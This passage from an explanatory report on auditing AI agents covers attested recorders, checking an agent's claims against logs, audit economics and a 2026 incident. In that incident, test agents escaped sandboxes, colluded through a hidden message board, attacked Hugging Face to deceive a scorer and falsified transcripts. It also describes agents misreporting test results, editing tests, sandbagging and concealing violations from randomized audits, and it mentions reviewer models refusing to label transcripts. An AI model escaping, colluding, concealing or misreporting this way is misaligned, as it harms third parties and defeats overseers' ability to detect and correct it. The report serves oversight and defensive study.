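The TPM's measurements cover everything from the firmware to the recorder, so the trusted computing base is very large. An administrator of the machine may also be able to read the recorder's memory and copy its keys. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) addresses both problems by having the processor isolate one program or virtual machine from the rest of the computer, including its operating system and administrators. *AI Identity* lists Intel's SGX, which can protect part of a single program, Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, and Arm's TrustZone. The confidential virtual machines mentioned earlier are also TEEs. The processor measures what it loads into the protected area and signs a quote, as a TPM does, but there is much less software to measure.

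Large models run on graphics processors, and Nvidia has built a comparable mode into its data-centre chips since the H100. Such a chip has its own key and produces evidence about its own firmware, so the verifier needs evidence from both the main processor and the graphics chip. Birkholz and colleagues call such a machine a *composite device*, in which every part produces evidence and a lead part collects it. A log of commands or network connections hardly depends on the graphics chip, because the recorder runs on the main processor. The graphics chip does matter for establishing which model produced a reply.

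*AI Identity* calls TEEs the most powerful tool for audit logging and attestation, and says that a verifier can obtain proof that an agent is running "specific, unmodified code in an uncompromised environment". This proof doesn't establish what the agent will do, because the code is the harness, and how the agent uses it depends on the model's output. In the running example, the same unmodified harness could run all 214 tests or only 180. A recorder's behaviour is determined much more by its code, so attesting the recorder is more informative than attesting the agent.

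The same is true of *guardrails*, the programs that check an agent's actions against rules. *Agent Flight Recorder* proposes, as future work, to run the tool gateway in a TEE. At present, an outsider has to trust that the operator did not switch off the recording. With an attested gateway, the outsider could compare its measurement with a published version. This would show that the gateway had loaded the published rules, though not that the rules were good.

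The operator could still send the agent's calls around the gateway. Credential injection, described earlier, would prevent this for services that require a credential. If only the attested gateway holds the credential, every call the service accepts with that credential must have passed through the published software.

The recorder also needs its own TEE or, as in the 00SEVen system described earlier, a higher privilege level than the agent inside a shared one. A TEE protects its contents from the rest of the machine but not from each other. Without this separation, an agent in the same protected virtual machine as the recorder has the same opportunities to interfere with it as on an ordinary computer.

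A TEE also relies on the computer around it for storage, power and network access. The operator cannot forge the recorder's entries but can withhold them, cut the power, or restart the recorder from last week's encrypted log. After such a restart, the recorder may be unable to tell that newer entries existed. Published heads and counters that only increase solve this rollback problem for a TEE as they do for an ordinary log.

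In 2025, several research teams with physical access to servers used inexpensive devices on the memory connections to extract secrets from Intel's and AMD's protected environments, in some cases including the keys that sign quotes. Both companies replied that their products are not designed to resist such physical attacks. This is a particular gap for agent logs, because the party with physical access is often the same operator that the attestation is meant to guard against. An auditor can trust a quote more if the machine is in the data centre of a cloud company with no stake in the result.

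### Alterations that each proof can detect

A valid attestation quote proves only which recorder software and settings the machine loaded when it started. A matching root for an anchored log proves only that the entries it covers have not changed since the recorder published the root. The table applies both checks to ways the log in the running example could be wrong.

| What went wrong | Anchored log | Attestation |
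|---|---|---|
| The operator changed the second host's name a week later | Detects it | Does not |
| The operator installed a recorder that skips the second host | Does not | Detects it |
| The agent altered the test program to print "214 passed" | Does not | Does not |
| The recorder's buffer filled up and lost the connection event | Does not | Does not |
| The download took a route that the recorder does not cover | Does not | Does not |

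The third case is an authentic record of a false statement, like the falsified records that passed verification in Dai and colleagues' experiment. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a message in which Kelsey warned that cryptographic logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". Attestation makes it harder to run a recorder that falsifies entries, but the log's accuracy still depends on the data the recorder receives.

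The fourth and fifth cases are omissions, which neither a hash chain nor a signature can reveal. An attested recorder can partly address the fourth by writing its own count of lost events to the log, where nobody can later lower it. Only a second record, such as the second host's own log, would reveal the fifth.

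## Checking the agent's account against the records

A second record reveals an omission or a false statement only when somebody compares it with the agent's report. An investigator can make the comparison claim by claim:

1. Split the report into claims that a record could settle, and give each one a scope and a time.
2. For each claim, list the records that would contain an event if the claim were true or if it were false.
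3. Find those events, first by session identifier and then by time.
4. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or not covered by any record.

The third step can take the most work because the records identify sessions in different ways. A gateway entry includes the agent's name, while a proxy entry may include only the sandbox's. A kernel log identifies processes and containers, so the operator also needs a note of which container ran which session. The clocks used for the logs may also differ by a few seconds. In the running example, the connection to the second host appears in both the kernel log and the proxy log, so the operator can use the difference between its two timestamps to correct the times of the other entries.

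Sessions with several agents are harder to check. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the planning behind a decision is spread across the agents' contexts and the handoffs between them, so no single log contains all of it. The investigator has to link each agent's events separately and then follow the handoffs.

A single authentic event can contradict a claim that something never happened, but only a complete record can support such a claim. For example, an agent might report that it "contacted only the package index". If the proxy has no entry for a second host but its counter shows lost events, the claim should be marked "not covered", because the lost events could include a connection to another host. Nian and colleagues apply the same rule to policy checks, where a missing required field makes the assessment undecidable.

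### The running example in full

The table below assumes that the agent's commands ran inside the sandbox, that the proxy logged host names without decrypting traffic, and that the kernel recorder kept the test program's text output. It also adds two details to the example. First, the kernel log contains an earlier run of the three excluded test files, which ended with code 1 (failure), and no project file changed after that run. Second, the agent wrote that it had read the library's release notes in the description of the change it submitted through the gateway.

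| Claim | Kernel log | Gateway log | Proxy log | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The final test run included all 214 tests | The command excluded three files; the results file lists 180 tests | Nothing about commands in the sandbox | Nothing about tests | Contradicted |
| All 214 tests passed | The earlier run of the three files ended with code 1 | Nothing about commands in the sandbox | Nothing about tests | Contradicted |
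| The session contacted the package index | Connections to its address | No call to it | Two connections | Supported |
| The session contacted no other host | A successful connection to the second host | One call to the code-hosting service | An allowed connection to the second host | Contradicted |
| The agent read the release notes | No matching event | No matching call | No matching connection | Not covered |

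The mark for the first claim depends on its wording. The agent ran the three files earlier in the session, so "ran all 214 tests" would be true if earlier runs counted. But a developer reading the message wants to know about the finished code, so the claim should specify the final run.

A code of 1 is enough to contradict the second claim, "all passed", because it means at least one of the 34 tests failed, though not necessarily all of them.

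The gateway called the code-hosting service on the agent's behalf. Taken literally, the agent's claim that it "contacted only the package index" also excludes that service, but the developer expected the agent to submit its change and would probably not object. The connection to the second host contradicts the claim even if the call to the code-hosting service is allowed.

The evidence behind the marks also varies in strength. Two recorders independently captured the connection to the second host, but the marks for the tests depend on the kernel log alone, and the figure of 180 comes from the test program's own output. The developer can settle this by rerunning the 34 tests.

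### Claims that no record covers

The agent might have read the release notes with a web search tool that ran on the model provider's servers, or it might have invented the claim. In either case, all three logs would look exactly as they do in the table.

An investigator who treated claims marked "not covered" as false would blame an honest agent for a gap in the operator's recording, and the agent would appear less honest whenever the operator switched a recorder off. Treating those claims as true would be just as misleading, and if a developer used the marks in training, a model could learn to make claims that nobody can check.

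The investigator can ask the provider for its search log, test the claim directly, or leave it unresolved. An operator who counts these claims separately learns where to add a recorder.

### Events that the agent never mentioned

An investigator who only checks the claims in an agent's report cannot find events unrelated to those claims. If the closing message had ended with "all passed", no claim would have led the investigator to the second host. Such omissions were common in the file-review tests by Smyth and colleagues.

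The investigator therefore has to do a second search that starts from the events. This means listing everything consequential that happened in the session, such as connections to unfamiliar hosts, deletions, writes outside the project folder, uses of a credential and refused calls. Any event that the task doesn't explain needs another explanation, even if every claim in the agent's report is true.

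HarnessAudit, a testing framework by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), automates a search of this kind. Before a run, it derives rules from the task description. These specify which tools each agent may use, which files are out of scope, what information the agents may share and which milestones count as progress. The agents never receive the rules. During the run, the framework logs every tool call, resource access, message between agents and state change. It compares the log with the rules only after the run ends, so it does not have to rely on what the agents report.

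The benchmark has 210 tasks in eight areas, including finance, healthcare and software engineering. The requests are ordinary, and the danger is that an agent will choose the wrong record or reveal too much. Each task includes plausible decoys. The average task has 55 rules about which agent may use which tool, and about half of them are prohibitions.

The overall score multiplies safety by performance:

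score = A × (0.7C + 0.15V + 0.15P)

A measures how well the agents stayed within the rules, C how much of the task they completed, V whether their individual actions were valid, and P how well they coped with disturbances such as hidden instructions in a tool's output. An agent that completes everything but breaks many rules therefore scores badly. Liu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and harness, five of which appear here:

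| Model and harness | Rule-keeping (A) | Completion (C) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.29 |

The paper's text gives 0.32 as the best overall score, but its results table lists 0.41 for Gemini, and the formula also gives 0.41. The agents that completed the most work tended to break more rules, and violations increased with the number of actions. In the most common type of violation, an agent chose a reasonable tool but used it on a file or record that was out of scope. Checking only tool names would miss these violations, which is another reason for a gateway to log arguments.

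Fixed rules decide whether an agent crossed a boundary, but GPT-5.4 judges the open-ended parts of the score, including on its own runs. The coverage depends on the test environment, where agents can act only through the benchmark's tools. A company whose agents have a shell would need the kernel and network recorders described earlier to get comparable coverage.

### Test scores and the logs behind them

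A benchmark score can hide as much about a run as a closing message does. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a pass or a fail cannot show whether a test measured the intended skill, whether that skill will carry over to real work, or whether the agent did something dangerous on the way. They collected cases of each problem from published evaluations:

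- Some scores were too high. Agents in cybersecurity tests found the answers in online blogs, and coding agents copied solutions from a later version of the project they were supposed to fix.
- Other scores were too low. A scoring bug in one test suite led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- Passing work was sometimes unusable. The maintainers of software projects would have rejected half of the solutions that passed a well-known coding benchmark.
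- Some agents caused harm that the score concealed, such as refunding or charging a customer more than double the correct amount.

Kirgis and colleagues also examined τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test, using runs of 13 models. They found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks, including answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy. Without the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some increase was likely because they had developed their criteria from tasks that almost no agent solved, but they also checked each task by hand.

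Their logs come from the test harness and include the model's reasoning, so they are less independent than boundary records. The advice on method applies to both. An evaluator should decide on the question before reading the log, confirm that the log contains the information needed to answer it, and check a sample of the labels by hand. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also begins by defining the purpose.

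For rare and serious events such as a deleted database, Kirgis and colleagues recommend a search that misses as few of them as possible, because people can easily check the few cases it finds. That is practical only if the search doesn't produce thousands of false alarms.

### The cost of reading

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents produce intermediate actions faster than people can meaningfully review them. Operators therefore use software to flag suspicious actions and ask people to read only those. The share of flags that are false alarms depends heavily on how rare violations are.

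Suppose a company's agents take a million actions in a month, 1,000 of which are violations. The software flags 95% of the violations and 1% of the harmless actions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless actions | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 8.7% of the flags are real violations, because there are 999 harmless actions for each violation. At five minutes per flag, reading them all takes about 912 hours, or 23 working weeks for one person. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in ten flags out of eleven may start to read less carefully.

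Raising detection to 100% would hardly change the proportion of flags that are real, with 1,000 violations among 10,990 flags. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave 1,949 flags, nearly half of them real. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) studies a similar problem for regulators who monitor companies. When people must review each flag and there are too few reviewers, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the amount of detection, and a partial investment in monitoring can create a backlog without deterring anyone.

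A second check on the flagged actions can remove false flags. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 1,000 flags would remain, and 90% of them would be real. In practice, two language models may make the same mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* cites Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* on this problem. A second check that uses a different record, such as comparing the gateway's flags with the kernel log, is less likely to repeat the first check's mistakes.

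### AI reviewers

Having a language model read the records costs less than having people read them, but it is still expensive at scale. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) uses a cheaper check, called a gate, to decide which runs go to the model that does the full audit. In two simulated systems, with ten attacks and ten harmless runs each, the audit detected every attack without a false alarm, and the gate sent only one harmless run to the full audit.

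Larger tests in the same paper had less clear results. The auditor flags a session if it judges one action malicious or three actions suspicious. Without one of these two criteria, the full audit would have detected only 61.7% of the attacks, with false alarms on 7.4% of harmless sessions. At that rate, a company with 10,000 harmless sessions a day would get 740 false alarms.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several models as auditors on transcripts that people had labelled. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best auditors detected nearly all attempts to cheat on a task and about 80% of sandbagging. Hall and Thompson consider this very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but inadequate where an operator needs to catch almost every case. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts at all. *Efficient Auditing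 of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* similarly warns that a model trained to avoid harmful content may be unable to assess a log that contains it.

The largest published use of AI reviewers followed the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (covered in the next section). Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they considered a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time available. According to Hall and Thompson, the investigators spent roughly $400,000 on model usage for the analysis.

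The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to review transcripts. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Investigator Hjalmar Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators did not notice the model lying deliberately, but they were not confident that they would have detected it.

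An agent's ordinary wording can cause this kind of error, even if the agent doesn't address the reviewer or hide instructions in the log. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which some agents broke a rule by editing a test file or writing code that handled only the tested cases. Some described the violation in technical phrases such as "calibration expectation", which a reviewer could mistake for normal engineering. The model Kimi K3, by contrast, disclosed every violation.

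An operator can reduce this influence by having the reviewer read each session twice. On the first reading, the reviewer sees only events from boundary records, such as commands, exit codes, hosts and file changes, and flags anything that breaks a rule. These records still include some text that the agent chose, such as file names and arguments. On the second reading, the reviewer also sees the agent's messages and reasoning. If the reviewer then drops a flag, a person should check whether the agent's explanation is true. The second reading is still necessary because monitors generally do better with access to the reasoning, though Science News' *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* reports that they can falter when the reasoning is the main clue.

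### Random audits and agents that conceal

An operator who lacks the resources to check every session in full can check a random sample. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, use an economic model to work out when such sampling would deter misconduct.

In the model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the latter, it also decides how much effort to put into hiding it, for example by rewriting a command history. The provider commits in advance to a random process that selects evaluators or audits. The provider also writes the agent's training objective, including the penalty for a detected violation. Because the penalty is a lower training score, the provider can make it far larger than any fine a person could pay. The agent knows these rules and picks the option with the highest expected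 score.

In simplified notation, an agent's expected benefit from a violation is:

G − p × d × S − c

G is the agent's gain over taking the authorised action, p is the probability of an audit, d is the probability that an audit finds the evidence, and S is the penalty. Concealment lowers d but reduces the agent's payoff by c.

In an invented example, the penalty is 20. Without concealment, an audit finds the evidence 90% of the time. Concealment reduces the agent's payoff by 3 and lowers the detection rate to 20%. One agent would gain 4 from a violation and another would gain 10.

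| | Audit probability 10% | Audit probability 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the first agent, not concealing | 2.2 | −3.2 |
| Benefit to the first agent, concealing | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Benefit to the second agent, not concealing | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| Benefit to the second agent, concealing | 6.6 | 5.4 |

With few audits, both agents break the rule openly, and the operator catches each 9% of the time. With four times as many audits, the first agent stops, but the second starts hiding its violations, and the operator catches it 8% of the time (40% × 20%). An operator who counted only detected violations would find far fewer and might conclude that the problem had almost disappeared.

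A larger penalty can deter the second agent as long as some evidence survives. The agent gains 7 after concealment and before any penalty, and an audit has a 20% chance of finding the evidence. The audit probability multiplied by the penalty must therefore reach 7 ÷ 0.2, or 35. If one session in 100 is audited, a penalty of 3,500 would be enough.

If the agent could erase all the evidence for the same cost of 3, d would be zero. The agent would keep its gain of 7 whatever the penalty, even if the operator audited every session. Gans and Holden prove more generally that if agents can erase evidence for less than they gain from a violation, no penalty or audit frequency deters every type of agent. The provider then has to improve the evidence, make concealment harder or reduce the gain. This is a separate argument for boundary records, because a log the agent cannot alter makes rare audits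 more effective.

Rare audits also work only if the agent cannot find out in advance which sessions the operator will check. If it can find out by spending some resources, the operator must audit at or above a minimum frequency, however large the penalty. Operators should therefore select sessions after they end, using a random process that agents cannot access.

The model also covers impossible tasks. If stopping earns nothing and the worst penalty is losing the reward for the task, an agent has nothing to lose by trying a forbidden method. Giving it credit for stopping honestly means it has something to lose. Gans and Holden argue that two conditions failed in the Hugging Face incident, because the penalty was too small and the agents could learn about the evaluator in advance, but that the evidence of the main violation survived.

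The working paper presents a theory without an experiment and has not been peer-reviewed. The theory assumes that agents respond exactly to expected penalties. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a penalty written into a training objective may not change what a real agent prefers, and that an agent using the provider's computers may spend none of its own resources on concealment.

### Privacy and retention

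Checking an agent's account against the records exposes more personal data than keeping the records separate. A proxy log with host names and a kernel log with process numbers may reveal little about anyone. Once an investigator links them with the transcript, they show what a developer asked for, when they worked and which services they used, and may also expose customers whose data the agent handled. An operator can limit this exposure by keeping the table that matches sessions to people under separate control and linking the logs only for sessions under review.

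Kirgis and colleagues expect developers to resist releasing logs because of privacy, trade secrets and the risk that test answers leak into training data. They propose anonymising the logs and giving independent evaluators restricted access. Both measures have drawbacks. If the operator replaces every host name with a code, for example, the evaluator can count the hosts but cannot tell whether the second one belonged to the package index. Using a consistent code for each customer or file at least preserves the links between events.

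Short entries take up far less space than full transcripts, decrypted traffic and file snapshots, which also contain most of the private data. At 512 bytes per event, the size in the Agent Flight Recorder prototype, 1,000 agents that each produce 100,000 events a day would fill about 19 terabytes in a year, which a large company can afford to store.

The operator could therefore delete full content after a few weeks and keep times, hosts, exit codes and fingerprints for longer. However, an incident may go unnoticed until the content has gone. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's agents broke into systems for two months before anyone noticed. A 30-day limit would have deleted the content from the first month. Any deletion schedule needs a way to stop it as soon as somebody suspects an incident.

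Deleting records can also make past findings impossible to reproduce. If the proxy and kernel entries for the second host are deleted, a later investigator who repeats the check will have to mark "contacted only the package index" as "not covered" instead of "contradicted". The operator should keep the events behind each "contradicted" mark for as long as anyone might dispute it.

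## What the records showed in the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. Their actions left records at both companies, but OpenAI did not recognise the intruders as its own agents until a week after the attack.

According to OpenAI, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran for them. They used this service to exchange messages and reach the internet. From 11 to 13 July, they took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the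 test's automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

No agent is known to have told a human about the cheating or the attack, so their discovery depended on alerts and logs. METR had a model search all the transcripts it received for agents that considered telling someone. It found between three and six, none of which did so.

### The records and their holders

| Record | Holder | What it revealed | What it left open |
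|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts from a security monitoring tool | OpenAI | A scan of the research network on 27 June; unusual identity-related calls on 19 July | The purpose and extent of the activity |
| Log of a web cache, a controlled service for reading web pages | OpenAI | Agents writing to a Hugging Face repository on 26 May | The reason for the request |
| Files and settings stored in the package service | OpenAI | Messages between agents; unauthorised administrator accounts | Which session wrote each message |
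| Transcripts with reasoning traces | OpenAI | The agents' plans and their awareness of breaking the rules | Exact times; activity lost when containers reset |
| Files in an outside storage account | A platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1 | Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected | How the agents obtained them |
| Hugging Face's own records | Hugging Face | The intrusion, with an OpenAI host name and the same storage account | The intruders' instructions and reasons |

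### Alerts that did not lead to recognition

People noticed part of the problem before any alert. OpenAI reports that around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The web cache logged the agents' first confirmed write to an outside platform on the same day. OpenAI has found no evidence that this write was connected to the July attack, but the write showed that agents could change things outside the company.

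On 27 June, the monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and noticed that the agents were using the package service as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A network scan may not look alarming during a test of hacking skills, because the log entry doesn't show whether the scan was part of the task.

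The next alert came on 5 July, after heavy agent activity had made the package service unavailable. This time, responders found an unauthorised account and other changes that showed someone had gained administrator-level control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI brought a rebuilt service online and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

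The responders found the message board in June, which OpenAI treated as part of a test, and the takeover in July, which it treated largely as a security flaw to repair. OpenAI says that when the service was rebuilt, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of the message board or what the communication between agents meant. More logging would not have fixed this, because the relevant facts had already reached someone at the company. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

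The alert that began the response came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face. It flagged unusual requests involving identities (the accounts and permissions that programs use) in connection with the package service. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face attack, but without it, that attack might have been discovered later.

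Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report any use of them. But if the credentials allowed changes to the sensors, the tool's later records would fail the transitive test described earlier, and an investigator would need to confirm those records from another source.

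### How the two companies matched their findings

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing of OpenAI's internal investigation. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, according to OpenAI, three details connected the two cases:

- **Credentials.** OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the outside storage account and warned the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response.
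- **A host name.** The name of OpenAI's package service appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- **An account.** Hugging Face had also come across the storage account in which OpenAI found the credentials.

All three details are unlikely to turn up together in unrelated incidents, though each match alone could have another explanation. Two unrelated intruders can obtain the same leaked credential, and a company's host name may appear in the logs of a service it uses. The storage account belonged to an outside user whose own credential had leaked, so others might have used it too. The match was also convincing because each company had found the details in its own investigation before they compared findings.

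Hugging Face published its technical account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes Hugging Face's account as the more technical of the two, with lines of code and evidence from the company's systems. OpenAI's 37-page report is almost entirely text, followed by a timeline.

Investigators can also check the two sets of records against each other. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the intruders on 13 July, and METR found that the agents' transcripts support this date. Some agents wrote that their credentials had stopped working. One misread the cause and decided to wait for the service to recover.

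Hugging Face's records also include text that the agents wrote, which has to be read with more caution. One agent submitted a malicious code change under the title "Draft: CI diagnostics", as if the change were meant to check the automatic build system. Hugging Face's copy of the title is authentic, but the title is still the agent's own description of the change. The model that METR used to review the transcript did not clearly identify the change as deceptive.

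### One credential for many workloads

Within OpenAI, actions were harder to trace to particular agents. OpenAI explains that many research workloads shared a credential for the package service, by design, so that agents could install software.

No one could tell from the account name in the service's log which session had written a file. The same problem occurs when a gateway uses one account for all agents. With a shared account, the operator also can't revoke one agent's access without cutting off all the others.

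An investigator can still identify the agent if the log entry includes the container's network address and the operator has kept a list of which container ran which session. Otherwise, the investigator has to search the transcripts for the command that wrote the file. The agents often signed their messages with names such as PHASEONE10841, but they chose these names themselves.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads on 5 and 6 July. This ended some of the agents' access but did not by itself give each workload its own identity. OpenAI's timeline for 9 July still lists access tokens that the rebuilt service had issued to anonymous callers. OpenAI had designed the environment's controls partly to prevent "insufficient attribution" of a model's network actions.

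### The data that METR and Redwood received

Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked with two records of the same events: a copy of the main message board, with about 1.2 million entries, and the set of about 1,300 transcripts from the previous section. Many of the board's entries were fragments of files, and METR reduced the entries to more than 70,000 distinct messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

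The investigators could use the message board to test whether the transcripts were complete, because the package service had stored the messages separately. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They sampled messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages related to the attack, they could trace only three to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

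OpenAI then searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board and gave the investigators 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact tool call and another six only to an agent. METR concludes that the agents in this larger set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but parts of many transcripts were missing, so the set contained only a little over 90% of it.

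The first selection was not necessarily an attempt to hide anything, since a search for known signs of an intrusion will miss agents that helped in ways nobody has thought to search for. But an auditor who had received only the 285 transcripts, without the message board, would have had no good way to find out how much was missing.

### Missing times and missing activity

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing resources available. The investigators therefore looked for points where a tool's output had given an agent the current time, and estimated the rest by spacing the steps between those points evenly.

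For example, if an agent received the time 10:00 at step 40 and 11:00 at step 100, this method would place step 70 at 10:30. The estimate would be wrong if a slow command at step 50 had taken most of the hour. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 tool calls so that METR could check the method, and most of METR's estimates were quite accurate. A recorder that added the time to each action would have made this work unnecessary.

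METR estimates that the transcripts are missing 3% to 4% of what the agents did after they found the board, because container resets removed it. In two cases from the sample, both involving the same agent, the board still held a message that a reset had removed from the agent's transcript. The reset had also returned the agent's context to an earlier state, and the agent wrote in its reasoning that it was seeing its own messages but didn't remember sending them. Even an honest answer from this agent about what it had posted would have left those messages out.

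Agents also communicated outside the main board, including through other parts of the package service and files on external platforms. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the package service. METR's understanding is consistent with that estimate, but METR did not investigate it carefully.

The records also do not explain why many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but does not know why. A log of when and why OpenAI's systems stopped each session could settle this.

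The message board may not be fully intact, because on 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied it, agents gained administrator rights over the machines that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages, because every attempt it found had failed and they had little reason to try, but it cannot rule this out. If an outsider had received a fingerprint of the board before 19 July, investigators could have used it to check the messages posted up to then.

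The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI, however, says that it observed attempts to manipulate tool records, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different record, or if OpenAI's observations did not include the cases METR found. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not address the difference.

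### OpenAI's control over the review

OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier message boards in training and the July attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions covered the agents' behaviour and reasoning, but not how well the safeguards had worked or how OpenAI had handled the investigation. The review therefore largely left out the three alerts, although two of them fell within its dates.

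The investigators could request data from OpenAI but could not retrieve it themselves. They also could not run new tests on the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. METR saw only one transcript from before the package service was rebuilt on 6 July, and no messages from the ten days before the rebuild. OpenAI assured the investigators that those days contained no critical steps.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from reasoning traces to 30 and withheld some figures to protect trade secrets. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, apart from cases it marks in the text. METR also changed some emphasis and tone after receiving OpenAI's comments.

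METR says its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledges that these concerns influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but stands by its main claims. It took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It credits OpenAI with sharing data generously and inviting the investigators back when the first data proved incomplete.

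Forlini criticises OpenAI's report for omitting the exact prompt that researchers gave the agents, and OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment on this. METR reports that the instructions told each agent to use one specified vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail the task. That account supports the view that the attack was outside the agents' instructions, but outsiders still can't check the full wording.

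### The claim about reasoning traces

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of reasoning traces would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Before the incident, this monitoring focused on employees' use of coding agents rather than research runs like these.

The transcripts make the claim plausible. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and METR found that agents often recognised in their reasoning that they were doing something unintended. METR searched for agents that planned to manipulate their reasoning to fool the scorer, and found none. The reasoning in this incident may therefore have been more reliable than some of the recorded tool calls, even though it is a self-report and the tool calls came from the harness.

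But OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack, and says hindsight had improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour. It does not publish the test behind the claim or how many false alarms the same monitor would raise on ordinary runs. The review by METR and Redwood did not cover the claim. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra also suggest that future models may write less revealing traces.

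An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and in June nobody did. To address this, OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, the staff who let the June run continue would have had to justify that decision. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers.

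OpenAI is also adding ways to collect records that don't depend on reasoning, including more sensors on host machines, a common standard for monitoring identities and networks, and *tripwires*, which are decoys that no legitimate program should touch. Any contact with a tripwire is suspicious, whatever explanation an agent gives.

### The German wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published by Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues on 4 September 2026, describes about 18,000 posts by another group of agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were working on timed web research tasks and used public sites to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Most of the posts were on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki about programming.

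Activity on the wiki began on 24 May and rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in the following week, according to Willison. It stopped on 22 June, except for a brief return on 1 and 2 July. Von Arx and Byrd found the posts only in late August, while searching for signs of unauthorised agents. They could still read almost all the posts because the wiki kept its edit history, including old versions of pages that a moderator had deleted. But the wiki did not save very short edits, so a few deleted pages are lost.

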